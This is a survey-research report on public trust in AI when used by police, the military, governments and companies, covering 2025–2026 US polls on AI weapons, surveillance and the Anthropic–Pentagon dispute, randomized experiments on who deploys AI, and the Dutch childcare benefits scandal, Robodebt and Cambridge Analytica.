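Every group has more confidence in the police than in large technology companies, but the gap is 33 points among white adults and 12 among non-white adults. The non-white group is small and combines Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans, so its average may hide differences between them.

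The police's lead over large technology companies in public confidence almost disappears when the question is about AI. In Gallup's poll, net confidence (the top two answers minus "very little" and "none") was about +24 for the police and −21 for large technology companies. A month earlier, in Morning Consult's poll on using AI responsibly, net trust was −16 for law enforcement and −18 for large technology companies. The polls used different scales and methods, but those differences can hardly explain a drop in the lead from 45 points to 2. Many Americans who have confidence in the police evidently doubt that officers would use AI well.

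Neither poll mentions facial recognition, so the 20-point lead of 2019 may still hold for that tool. Unlike technology companies, police forces have an obvious reason to search for faces.

### Surveillance by the federal government

People may support a tool that finds wanted people but not one that watches everybody. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult ran for the advocacy group in March, asked 2,200 adults whether they trusted the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them or violating Americans' rights. About 27% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust, while 60% had little or none.

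Support for the surveillance itself varies with how pollsters describe it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, commissioned another Morning Consult poll in late February and reported it in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about surveillance in March.

| Poll | What respondents judged, paraphrased | For (%) | Against (%) |
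|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | The military using AI in surveillance for security purposes | 45 | 44 |
| ITIF | AI mass surveillance: necessary for safety, or too dangerous and a violation of privacy | 30 | 54 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | The government using AI to track Americans' communications and movements continuously | 24 | 62 |

Quinnipiac's question includes a reason for the surveillance but does not specify who is being watched. The question from Americans for Responsible Innovation includes no reason and makes clear that the respondent could be a target. In the ITIF poll, 46% thought the government should be able to use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a warrant. Many Americans seem to accept the technology when a judge limits it, which is consistent with British approval of police facial recognition.

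### Weapons that use AI

The recent polls on AI weapons discussed here were all taken among Americans during Donald Trump's second term, so they measure opinion only of the US military under his presidency.

Americans are more willing to see their military develop autonomous weapons that use AI if other countries do so first. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit group, in which 48% opposed the United States developing such weapons and 39% supported it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) notes that this echoes how US defence officials describe competition with China.

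The prospect of an advantage over China has a similar effect. Anderson, Shaw and Classen (2025), in *National Defense Survey*, report a poll of 2,507 adults for the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation. Asked about putting more AI into military systems, 27% called it a good idea and 24% a bad one, while 47% said it was too soon to say. The share in favour rose by 11 points after the pollsters told respondents that military experts thought it could give the United States a strategic advantage over China. Opinions did not change when the pollsters then added that US policy already keeps humans in charge of AI systems, especially in lethal situations.

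One possible explanation is that people do not believe the promise of human control. But some respondents may have assumed that such rules existed, and the China argument may have already persuaded some people whom the safeguards would otherwise have persuaded. To separate these explanations, the pollsters would have had to tell a randomly chosen group only about the safeguards.

Most respondents want a human to control lethal force. In the ITIF poll, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, about 72% supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force, but only 57% disagreed, and 29% agreed, that AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life. At least 15% therefore supported the requirement without rejecting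 such weapons. Because people tend to agree with pollsters' statements, the share who firmly want human control is probably closer to 57% than 79%.

The parties no longer agree when asked what the military may do with AI now. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 36% of adults supported the military using AI to select targets and 51% opposed it. Republicans supported it by 56% to 27%, and Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. This is compatible with their earlier agreement, since a human can still approve a target that software has picked. Republicans may be more comfortable with that arrangement because they trust the people now giving the orders, or because they support military power more in general. Separating these reasons would require asking the same question under a Democratic president.

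### The armed forces and the government of the day

People often have more confidence in the armed forces than in the government that commands them. In Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026), which covers 136 countries, a median of 72% of adults were confident in the military and 50% in the national government. The gap is larger in democracies. Median confidence in the military was at least 70% under every type of political system, while median confidence in the national government was 41% in electoral democracies, 47% in liberal democracies and 62% in autocracies, where some people may hesitate to criticise their rulers.

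Americans also distinguish between the military and the president. In February 2026, 27% trusted Trump's decisions on using military force abroad and 56% had little or no trust in them, according to the AP-NORC Center (2026). In Gallup's June poll, Democrats were 38 points more confident in the military than in the presidency. But confidence in the military also differed by party, and was 46 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* concludes that Americans' confidence now varies with who holds power.

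Confidence in the armed forces also depends on what people are asked about. Anderson and his co-authors found that 81% of Americans had at least some confidence in the military's ability to keep the country safe, but only 67% in its ability to act in a professional and nonpolitical manner. The lower figure reflects confidence in the military's integrity rather than its competence, and integrity is what matters when citizens fear that the state might use AI against them.

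Like the police's, the military's reputation does not carry over to decisions about AI. When the 2026 ITIF poll asked whom people trusted most on such decisions, the military and AI companies each got 14%. An independent scientific or ethics review board came first with 22%, and 25% weren't sure. In 2018, by contrast, Americans had slightly more confidence in the military than in technology companies to develop AI. The ITIF question allowed only one choice, so anyone who trusted the military but preferred a review board was not counted as trusting the military.

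### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave the American public a real case to consider. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that the company rejected the Pentagon's "best and final" offer hours before a deadline in late February. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued.

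OpenAI took over as a supplier. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the company would push for the same two limits.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, defends that position. It argues that a company's terms of service should not override the military's lawful missions, and that Anthropic already had the protection it wanted because the government says mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. But a promise to obey the law reassures only people who trust the government to interpret the law fairly and follow it. Anthropic's supporters have a similar problem, since nobody elected the company to set limits on the armed forces. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting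 in the Public Interest*, call for renovating democratic structures rather than preferring the more ethical company.

Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Next Web reported that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

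### Whose side the public took

Few polls asked about the dispute, and the useful ones date from February and March, before either ruling. The most direct, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), surveyed 1,541 registered voters online from March 8 to 12. The question stated that Anthropic's rules limit military uses of its technology to prevent misuse, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions.

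| Side taken (%) | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47 | 78 | 60 | 14 |
| Hegseth and the Department of War (the Pentagon) | 31 | 4 | 17 | 62 |

In Change Research's survey, Republicans sided with Hegseth by more than four to one, which contradicts the pollster's claim that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines". Voters from military families preferred Anthropic by 44% to 35%.

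The ITIF poll, conducted on February 25, before the designation, asked whether penalising Anthropic was government overreach or necessary for national security. Of the adults polled, 47% called it overreach and 29% called it necessary. Among those who had heard of the dispute, the figures were 50% and 35%. In that group, 57% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called it overreach, while 44% of Republicans called it necessary.

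Republicans were more sympathetic to company restrictions when the question didn't mention Anthropic or Hegseth. In the same ITIF poll, 43% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats said private AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, including for surveillance and autonomous weapons. That gap was 15 points, compared with 64 points two weeks later when a different poll asked people to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth. Part of the increase must come from the two weeks of public argument and from differences between the polls, one of adults and the other of registered voters. But many people probably also inferred their party's position from the mention of a member of Trump's cabinet.

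The answer options also affected the results. Change Research asked separately what should happen if a company did not want the military to use its software for certain purposes, and 42% said the company should have the right to decide, 23% wanted a compromise and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked what the government should do if a company refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Respondents chose negotiating limits (41%), banning the company from doing business in the United States (16%) or compelling it to allow these uses (12%), and 31% weren't sure. The survey had no option for respecting the refusal, so "negotiate" must have included both people who supported the company outright and people who wanted a compromise.

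The poll's sponsor was not neutral, since the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation (Rocco, 2026, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*). Demand Progress (2026), also an advocacy group, polled 1,251 likely voters and found that 53% thought the government should not be able to compel AI companies to give the military unrestricted access for its operations. When the access was for analysing Americans' personal data, the share was 66% overall and 52% among Republicans. Opposition to the government therefore seems to be more bipartisan on surveillance of citizens than on military operations.

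Background given before a question can also bias the answers. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) told respondents that Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans and that the government had then "blacklisted" it, then asked what they thought about AI in war. The firm reports praise for Anthropic across party lines, but people who hear only one side's case tend to favour that side, and the question did not ask them to choose a side.

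The results of online polls can also depend on which company's panel the respondents come from. EMI Research Solutions (2026), a market research firm, asked whether people supported AI firms working with the government on national security or defence. Overall, 31% were in favour and 32% against, but support ranged from 22% to 42% across panels. That 20-point range is wider than the 16- to 18-point lead for Anthropic's side in the Change Research and ITIF polls. The lead is more credible because two firms found it with different samples and questions, but its size is uncertain.

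In the ITIF poll, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute and 12% had heard a lot. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* described a fraying social contract among AI companies, the government and the public. More people had probably heard of the dispute by then, since the Pentagon had designated the company in the meantime, but many respondents in these polls must still have been reacting to a short description.

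People could side with Anthropic without trusting AI companies. Only 14% of adults in the ITIF poll trusted such companies most on decisions about AI, although 53% would let them restrict how their technology is used. This is clearest among Democrats, 65% of whom had little or no confidence in US companies on AI in Pew's February survey. In March, 78% of Democratic voters sided with Anthropic. Unless Democratic voters are very different from other Democrats, at least four in ten of these voters sided with Anthropic while doubting the industry. They were probably endorsing its proposed limits on the state, or opposing Hegseth, more than endorsing the company.

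## Experiments that change who runs the system

In the Ada and Turing survey, British people rated AI that scores loan applicants above AI that checks welfare claims, but the survey could not show whether the operator or the task caused the difference. Researchers can separate the two by randomly varying one and keeping the other the same.

### What random assignment adds to a poll

Suppose researchers describe a program that checks people's finances. They tell a randomly chosen half of their respondents that a bank runs it, and the other half that a benefits office does. Because the split is random, both groups should contain about the same shares of pensioners, Labour voters and people who like AI. If the first group is more favourable, either the mention of the bank made the difference or that group happened to include more people who were already favourable. With 1,000 people in each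 group, luck can easily produce a gap of three or four percentage points, but hardly ever a gap of ten.

Random assignment also shows the direction of cause and effect. The OECD found that people who trust their government expect more of its AI, but liking AI might have raised their trust, or general optimism might have raised both. In an experiment, researchers assign the descriptions at random, so respondents' attitudes cannot affect which one they read. Unrepresentative samples also distort the results less. Technology enthusiasts will overrate the program in both versions, but the difference between versions stays the same unless enthusiasts react to banks differently from other people.

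However, respondents still judge an imaginary system from a few lines of text, and changing one word may change more than the researchers intended. "Bank", for example, suggests profit and customers who can switch to a competitor, as well as private ownership.

The experiments come in two main forms. In a vignette experiment, each person reads a short scenario in which one or two details vary. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options with several features that all vary at random, so researchers can compare how much each feature affects people's choices.

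### One choice between two visa systems

*Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment run in December 2019 with 2,143 UK residents. One task concerned applications for work visas, which are decided by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration. Respondents saw pairs of processes like this one.

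| Feature | Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the government per application | £10 | £100 |
| Appeal against the decision | Possible | Possible |
| Who developed the algorithm | Home Office | University researchers |
| Share of the decision made by the algorithm | 100% | 100% |
| Correct decisions | 99% | 80% |
| Details of how the algorithm works | Available on request | Not public |

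Each person chose which of two processes they would rather see the Home Office use, and rated the fairness of both. They did this for five pairs, with new features drawn each time. The 1,958 people whose screens worked properly judged nearly 20,000 processes. In about a third of these, the algorithm was described as developed by private companies.

To measure the effect of a private developer, the researchers compared how often people chose processes that used a privately developed algorithm with how often they chose processes that used a Home Office algorithm. They also randomized the other features, so the two kinds of algorithm were equally accurate and cost the same on average. Statisticians call the difference between the two rates an average marginal component effect.

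| Change in one feature | Effect on how often people chose the process (points) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 90% instead of 80% | +8 |
| Accuracy of 99% instead of 80% | +18 |
| Algorithm from a private company instead of the Home Office | −5 |
| Algorithm from university researchers instead of the Home Office | −1 |
| No appeal | −9 |
| Cost of £100 instead of £10 | −8 |
| Cost of £1,000 instead of £10 | −20 |
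| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 |

If two processes differed only in the developer, an effect of 5 points means that roughly 55% of people would choose the Home Office algorithm and 45% the private one. More people would choose a company's algorithm that is right nine times in ten than a Home Office algorithm that is right eight times in ten, because the extra accuracy adds 8 points, outweighing the 5-point effect of the developer. In the example above, Process 1 gains 18 points from accuracy, 8 from cost, 3 from openness and 1 from its developer, so about 80% of people should choose it. These estimates are rough because each effect is an average over every combination of the other features.

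The ranking of the features also depends on the values the researchers chose. Raising accuracy from 80% to 99% cuts wrong decisions from 20 in 100 to one, but if the options had been 95% and 96%, accuracy would have looked trivial. "A private company" is also vague, and in the 2018 American poll Facebook scored far below "tech companies" in general. The weight respondents gave to cost is hard to interpret because the article's list of features describes it as a cost to the applicant, while the example screen describes it as a cost to the government.

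Horvath and colleagues expected people to mind a private developer less when officials made more of the decision, but they found no sign of this. People minded a private developer about as much whether officials made none of the decision or three quarters of it.

Respondents also judged systems for issuing local parking permits, which more of them might have to use. A missing right of appeal lowered these systems' scores by 11 or 12 points, slightly more than in the visa task. Keeping personal data from other departments raised them by 7 or 8. The developer did not vary in these tasks.

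In every version of the visa task, the Home Office ran the system and an official processed the application, so the experiment varied who built the algorithm but not who deployed it. Respondents could not reject both processes, so the experiment measures which one they preferred, and even someone who wanted no AI in visa decisions had to choose. Respondents could also read six facts about each system in a table, which almost nobody dealing with a real visa office could do.

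### Borrowing a company's reputation

The British respondents slightly preferred the state's own algorithm. In countries where people trust companies much more than the government, using a respected supplier might instead increase trust in the government, an effect political scientists call trust transfer.

Chen, Kombo and colleagues (2026), in *Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya*, tested the idea on My County Hub, an online portal that does not use AI. Kenyans can use it to pay for parking, business permits and land rates. Safaricom, the country's largest telecommunications company, developed it with county governments. In early 2024, 11,290 people in and around Nairobi read that the portal was being launched by their county government, by Safaricom or by the two in partnership.

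People who read about the partnership between the county government and Safaricom trusted the county government no more than people who read about the county government alone. Compared with the county-only group, people who read about Safaricom alone trusted the county government 0.02 points less on a four-point scale, but were 0.05 points more willing to use the portal. Two thirds of the Safaricom-only group asked for more information, against 61% of the county-only group.

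Chen and colleagues suggest that people who see a company doing the state's work may begin to wonder what the state is for. A drop of 0.02 is tiny, and only a very large sample could detect it. The drop was bigger among the 16% of respondents who distrusted their county government from the start. Within this group, it was 0.15 points for those who trusted Safaricom and 0.28 for those who did not trust Safaricom either.

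Trust had little room to rise, since 81% of the sample already trusted both Safaricom and the county. The sample was also young, mostly male and 43% students, partly because participants recruited others. The Kenyan government owns 35% of Safaricom, so people who know this may not see the company as an independent judge of the state.

The Kenyan result still complicates a 2024 survey, cited by Chen and colleagues, in which people in 19 of 21 countries trusted public–private partnerships more than government on the safe use of AI. People may like a partnership because they like the private partner, and think no better of the government for joining it. If the Kenyan result carries over to AI, a ministry that buys a well-known firm's chatbot could gain users without becoming more trusted.

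### The same police tool in different hands

In both of those experiments a government body was responsible for the service. *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) varied who deployed the system, although both deployers were public. Between November 2021 and January 2022, 4,198 Americans each read one of eight versions of a scenario about AI in policing.

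The scenarios varied in three ways. The agency was either the respondent's local sheriff's office, which polices a county, or the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The tool either predicted where crime was likely or searched the agency's own cases for misconduct by officers. Half the scenarios added that the agency did not yet have the resources and expertise to use the tool fully. Every scenario mentioned critics who said that such systems make errors and may violate privacy.

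Respondents then answered four questions on five-point scales. The table gives the average difference between the sheriff's and the FBI's versions.

| Question | Sheriff minus FBI |
|---|---|
| Trust the agency to use the tool responsibly | +0.27 |
| Willing to pay more tax for it | +0.14 |
| Willing to share personal data to improve it | +0.12 |
| Support the plan to use it | +0.07 |

Respondents clearly trusted the sheriff more than the FBI, but their support for the plan barely differed. Average support was 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, both just below the midpoint, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Someone may think the sheriff would handle the tool better and still not want anyone to have it.

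Party accounts for much of the difference in trust. Republicans trusted the sheriff more than the FBI by about 0.6 points, while strong Democrats trusted the FBI very slightly more. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so some respondents may have been judging the party rather than the office. Opinions of the FBI have probably changed since then, as trust in the government did in Pew's surveys when Donald Trump returned to office.

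The experiment had no version without AI. Republicans might trust the sheriff more than the FBI whether or not AI is involved, and the experiment cannot separate that general preference from a view about AI.

On average, people supported a tool for predicting crime about as much as one for catching misconduct. Republicans leaned towards the crime tool and Democrats towards the misconduct tool, and the two leanings cancelled out. Strong Democrats supported both tools more than strong Republicans did, although Democrats felt less warmly towards the police.

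Admitting a lack of expertise also made no difference, for the sheriff or for the FBI. This doesn't fit well with the theory that people trust institutions partly for their ability. Schiff and colleagues conclude that the public does not consider agencies' capacity, and worry that voters will not hold agencies accountable for it. But the other half of respondents read nothing about capacity, and may have already assumed that a police agency would struggle with new software. A version that praised the agency's expertise would have tested this.

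### What AI does to trust in the body that uses it

To measure how AI changes trust in an institution, researchers need to ask about the same institution with and without AI. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions* (Collins and Jones, 2023) made this comparison using one-question online surveys between July 2020 and April 2021. Some respondents said how far they trusted the people in charge of American companies "to do what is best for society", while others answered the same question about American companies that use AI systems. Separate random groups, most of them between 700 and 900 people, answered about police precincts, hospitals and government agencies.

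| Average trust (1 to 7) | No mention of AI | Uses AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.80 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.36 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.42 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.20 |

Without AI, companies scored 0.71 points higher on trust than government agencies. Using AI reduced that lead to 0.10 points, which is probably within sampling error for groups of this size.

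The gap between the most and least trusted of the four institutions also shrank, from 1.48 points without AI to 0.78 with it. One likely reason is that people answering the second question judge both the institution and AI, so their opinion of AI pulls every institution towards the same middling score. That would lower the score for the police and raise it for the government, which had the lowest score without AI. Collins and Jones similarly suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI, which would explain a boost they call "puzzling".

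The boost is statistically the weakest of the four results. Respondents may also have had different agencies in mind, such as a slow office that issues licences when asked about "government agencies" and NASA when asked about "government agencies that use Artificial Intelligence systems".

In the experiment, mentioning AI reduced trust in the police nearly twice as much as trust in companies. This agrees with the polls, in which the police's large lead over technology companies almost disappeared when the question was about AI. The polls differed in scale and method, whereas the experiment changed only whether AI was mentioned.

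Collins and Jones also tested smartphone apps, machine learning, mindfulness training and unconscious bias training, but only for companies and the police. Bias training reduced trust in companies slightly more than AI did. It also reduced trust in the police by 0.51 points, though AI clearly reduced it the most of the five. Part of the AI penalty may therefore be suspicion of anything new an institution adopts, although mindfulness training did little harm.

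The questions did not define AI or name a task, so one person may have thought of facial recognition and another of shift-scheduling software. The answers also predate ChatGPT. They span the handover from Trump to Joe Biden, which probably changed what people of each party thought about "government agencies".

### Faster service and less control

The small rise for government agencies raises the question of whether AI could improve a government's reputation if people knew what it was for. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read about three tasks: processing taxes, approving welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing a suspect on bail. For each task, they read a randomly chosen description of human officials doing the work as they do now, AI doing the routine parts with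 real advantages, or AI with the same advantages and one serious drawback.

The three drawbacks come from principal–agent theory, which studies what happens when one party delegates work to another that it cannot fully supervise. The state comes to depend on AI because it loses the staff who could do the work, people cannot properly challenge the AI's decisions, and nobody can see how the AI reaches those decisions.

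Trust in the government averaged 3.71 among people who read only about the benefits of AI, compared with 3.21 among those who read about human officials. The first group also felt less in control. Their agreement that the country was losing control of government decisions, or that anonymous forces decided things in their own lives, averaged 4.50 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.14. Both effects appeared in all three tasks.

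People thus gave the government credit for better results but felt further from its decisions. The OECD's respondents likewise expected more efficiency than openness or fair treatment from government AI. However, the AI version of the scenario introduced both AI and a better service. Some of the extra trust may have come from the better service, and people might also have trusted the government more if it had improved the service by hiring more staff. A version in which human officials achieved the same results would show how much of the extra trust was due to AI.

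Reading about any one of the drawbacks lowered trust below the level for human officials, even though the same text described the benefits. The sense of lost control rose to 5.36 among those who read that people could not properly challenge decisions, and to 5.43 for each of the other two drawbacks. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success". Governments adopt AI because it works, and public support falls later as people learn about its drawbacks. The experiment gives only indirect evidence for the later fall in support, because respondents read statements about the system's drawbacks just before answering. In real life, they would hear about the drawbacks from critics over years, while the government denied or fixed some of them.

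Trust also suffers when AI affects decisions outside government. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, randomly assigned 2,100 Hungarians to descriptions of decisions with human involvement or decisions supported by an automated system, in medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. People trusted decisions with human involvement more in every field except investment. The effect depended on the task, and participants didn't need to know which organisation ran the system.

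### Who should write the rules

A company can also take on the state's role as overseer by writing the rules for AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in aim (people's safety or innovation), author (government authorities or technology firms) and level (national or international).

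People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They chose proposals from governments only about 3 points more often than proposals from firms, but that average includes pairs in which both proposals came from the same source. When one came from a government and the other from a firm, people chose the government's proposal roughly 53% of the time.

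The preference for governments came from respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The Melbourne study also found that people in emerging economies trust large technology companies with AI much more than people in advanced economies do. People wanted governments to write the rules for AI in policing and war, but had no preference about who writes them for AI at work.

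The American result, that people prefer governments to write the rules, is at odds with the polls. In 2018 Americans had more confidence in technology companies than in the federal government to manage AI, and in 2026 more of them distrusted the federal government than AI companies to use it responsibly. Opinion may have changed since 2018, but people could also hold both views. A firm that writes the rules for its own industry has a conflict of interest, so someone who trusts it to run a good service may still not want it to regulate itself. The wording may matter too, since people could take "government authorities" to mean a specialist regulator and "federal government" to mean the president.

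Respondents rated even the less popular options, including rules written by firms, above the midpoint of the scale, so most seem to want AI regulated by somebody. Lundgren and Tallberg had expected people on the left to favour governments more than people on the right did, but found no such difference.

### The deployer against the task, accuracy and appeal

In both conjoint experiments, the choice between a public and a private body mattered about a quarter as much as the strongest feature. It made a difference of 5 points in the British visa task, compared with 20 for the highest cost and 18 for the best accuracy. In the seven-country experiment, it made a difference of 3 points, compared with 12 for safety. The right of appeal mattered nearly twice as much as having a public developer. One experiment varied who built the algorithm and the other varied who wrote the rules, but neither varied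 who deployed the system.

The experiments that varied the deployer used trust as a main outcome, and the deployer made more difference to it. Americans trusted their sheriff more than the FBI with the same tool, but their support for its use was barely higher. In the Kenyan experiment, naming the company slightly lowered trust in the county government but made people more willing to use the service. Studies that measure only acceptance may therefore miss the deployer's effect on trust, and those that measure only trust may overstate its effect on what people will accept or use.

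The polls are a better test of how much the task matters than the experiments are. In the Ada and Turing survey, cancer scans and welfare checks were more than a point apart on a scale from −3 to +3. The American experiment compared two police tools, and neither was more popular overall. In the British experiment, the benefits of AI had similar effects for tax, welfare and bail. But both experiments covered a narrower range of uses than the survey, and their scenarios described the tools in similar terms, so they do not contradict the finding that the task matters a great deal.

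Schiff and colleagues cite earlier research in which the actual performance of AI systems mattered much less than scholars expected, and suggest that people who cannot judge a system rely on their trust in whoever uses it. Respondents in the visa experiment were told each system's exact accuracy, so they may have had less need to rely on the operator's reputation.

Outside an experiment, that accuracy figure would come from the Home Office or its supplier. Someone who distrusts them has reason to doubt the figure, and may also doubt that an appeal would get a fair hearing. The visa experiment asked respondents to take both the figure and a fair appeal for granted, so it probably understates how much the operator matters in practice.

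None of the experiments on AI compares the same system run by a public body and by a company. The Kenyan experiment made this comparison, but with an online portal that does not use AI. Collins and Jones came closest among the studies of AI, but their respondents did not know what the AI did. A fuller test could describe software that assesses people's finances and randomly vary whether a ministry, a council, a bank or a contractor runs it. It could also vary how accurate the software is, whether people can appeal, and whether the operator or an independent auditor reports the accuracy. If trust in the operator matters mainly because people doubt its claims, an auditor's figure should shrink the gap between the ministry and the bank. The registration of a US experiment, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, describes a related design for AI assistants, in which only some respondents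 can choose a public-sector provider.

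## Failed systems, opt-outs and private suppliers

Respondents in an experiment lose nothing if the system they approve of turns out to be harmful. In the Netherlands and Australia, automated checks on welfare payments left many people facing debts they did not owe. Regular surveys measured trust in the state over the same years.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and hours of care, and settles the difference later. Parents must pay part of the bill themselves. In 2013, after news that Bulgarian fraudsters had cheated the benefits system, politicians demanded tougher checks. The tax authority, which pays the benefit, began to score applications with a risk model trained on past cases to identify features associated with mistakes. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand.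 One feature was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so a foreign parent was more likely to face a check than a Dutch parent with an otherwise identical application.

The heaviest losses came after the check, when officials could reclaim the whole year's benefit because a signature was missing or a parent had not paid all of her own share. A shortfall of a few hundred euros could become a debt of tens of thousands. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing rule until 2019. Officials also labelled many parents deliberate cheats, which barred them from repaying in instalments. Families lost homes and jobs, and the authorities took some of their children into care.

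A Dutch parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials, and the government resigned the next month. The data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million.

The risk model learned from data, so it was AI in the usual sense, but the tax authority used it only to select which applications to check. If the authority had picked applications at random, the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families over small errors, though the victims would have been a more even mix of Dutch and foreign parents.

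### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment benefit reported their earnings every fortnight, and the welfare agency, Centrelink, adjusted their payments. The tax office had yearly income figures from employers. From 2015 the government compared the two records in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, and in 2016 it automated most of the work. When the records did not match, Centrelink asked recipients to explain the difference, often with payslips from years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find the payslips, the system spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

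Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the system treats nearly all of her benefit as an overpayment. The calculation is correct only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year usually don't.

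Robodebt caused harm because officials stopped checking each case and left people to prove that they owed nothing. It used no AI, a spreadsheet could have done the calculations, and people could find the error without having to interpret an opaque model. An AI law limited to systems that learn from data would not have covered it.

In 2019 the Australian government conceded in court that it could not lawfully raise a debt from averaged income alone. By then it had demanded about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. It refunded the money it had collected, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging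 was probably unlawful. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after receiving debt notices.

### Trust before and after

National surveys show little sign that Robodebt reduced trust in government. In the Australian Election Study, which academics run after each federal election, 26% of voters in 2016 thought people in government could be trusted, 25% in 2019 and 30% in 2022. The large fall, from 43% in 2007, came before the scheme began. The 2022 survey followed the pandemic and a change of government, but came before the royal commission's report.

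The national figure would change little even if the scheme destroyed its victims' trust, because the 433,000 people were about 2% of Australian adults. If all of them had trusted the government before and none did afterwards, the figure would have dropped by two points, which is about the sampling error. The election study does not separate people who received debt notices from everyone else, so researchers would have to survey them directly to measure the loss.

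Dutch trust in the lower house of parliament fell steeply, from about 40% of people in 2019 to about a quarter in 2022, according to Statistics Netherlands. It was just over half in 2020, but that year is a poor baseline because trust rose in many countries early in the pandemic. The fall of about 15 points since 2019 is far too large to come from the victims themselves, who were well under 1% of the population. News coverage may have lowered trust among other people, but so may arguments over lockdowns, a record delay in forming a government and soaring energy prices in the same years. Two months after the government resigned, the prime minister's party again won the most seats, so voters did not clearly punish those in charge. The Dutch were also not among the most sceptical nations in the OECD's questions on government AI.

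### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known corporate case concerns data more than AI. An academic's personality quiz on Facebook collected data from the about 270,000 people who installed it and from their friends, up to 87 million people in all by Facebook's estimate. The data reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tried to predict voters' personalities and aim advertisements at them. Newspapers exposed this in March 2018. Cambridge Analytica closed within weeks, and in 2019 US regulators fined Facebook $5 billion.

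The Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, asked Facebook users whether the company was committed to protecting their privacy. The share who agreed fell from 79% in 2017 to 28% in April 2018. No survey of trust in government in these cases shows such a sudden fall. However, Ponemon asked specifically about what had gone wrong, while the Dutch and Australian surveys asked about politics in general. If a survey had asked whether Centrelink calculated debts correctly, agreement might have fallen just as fast.

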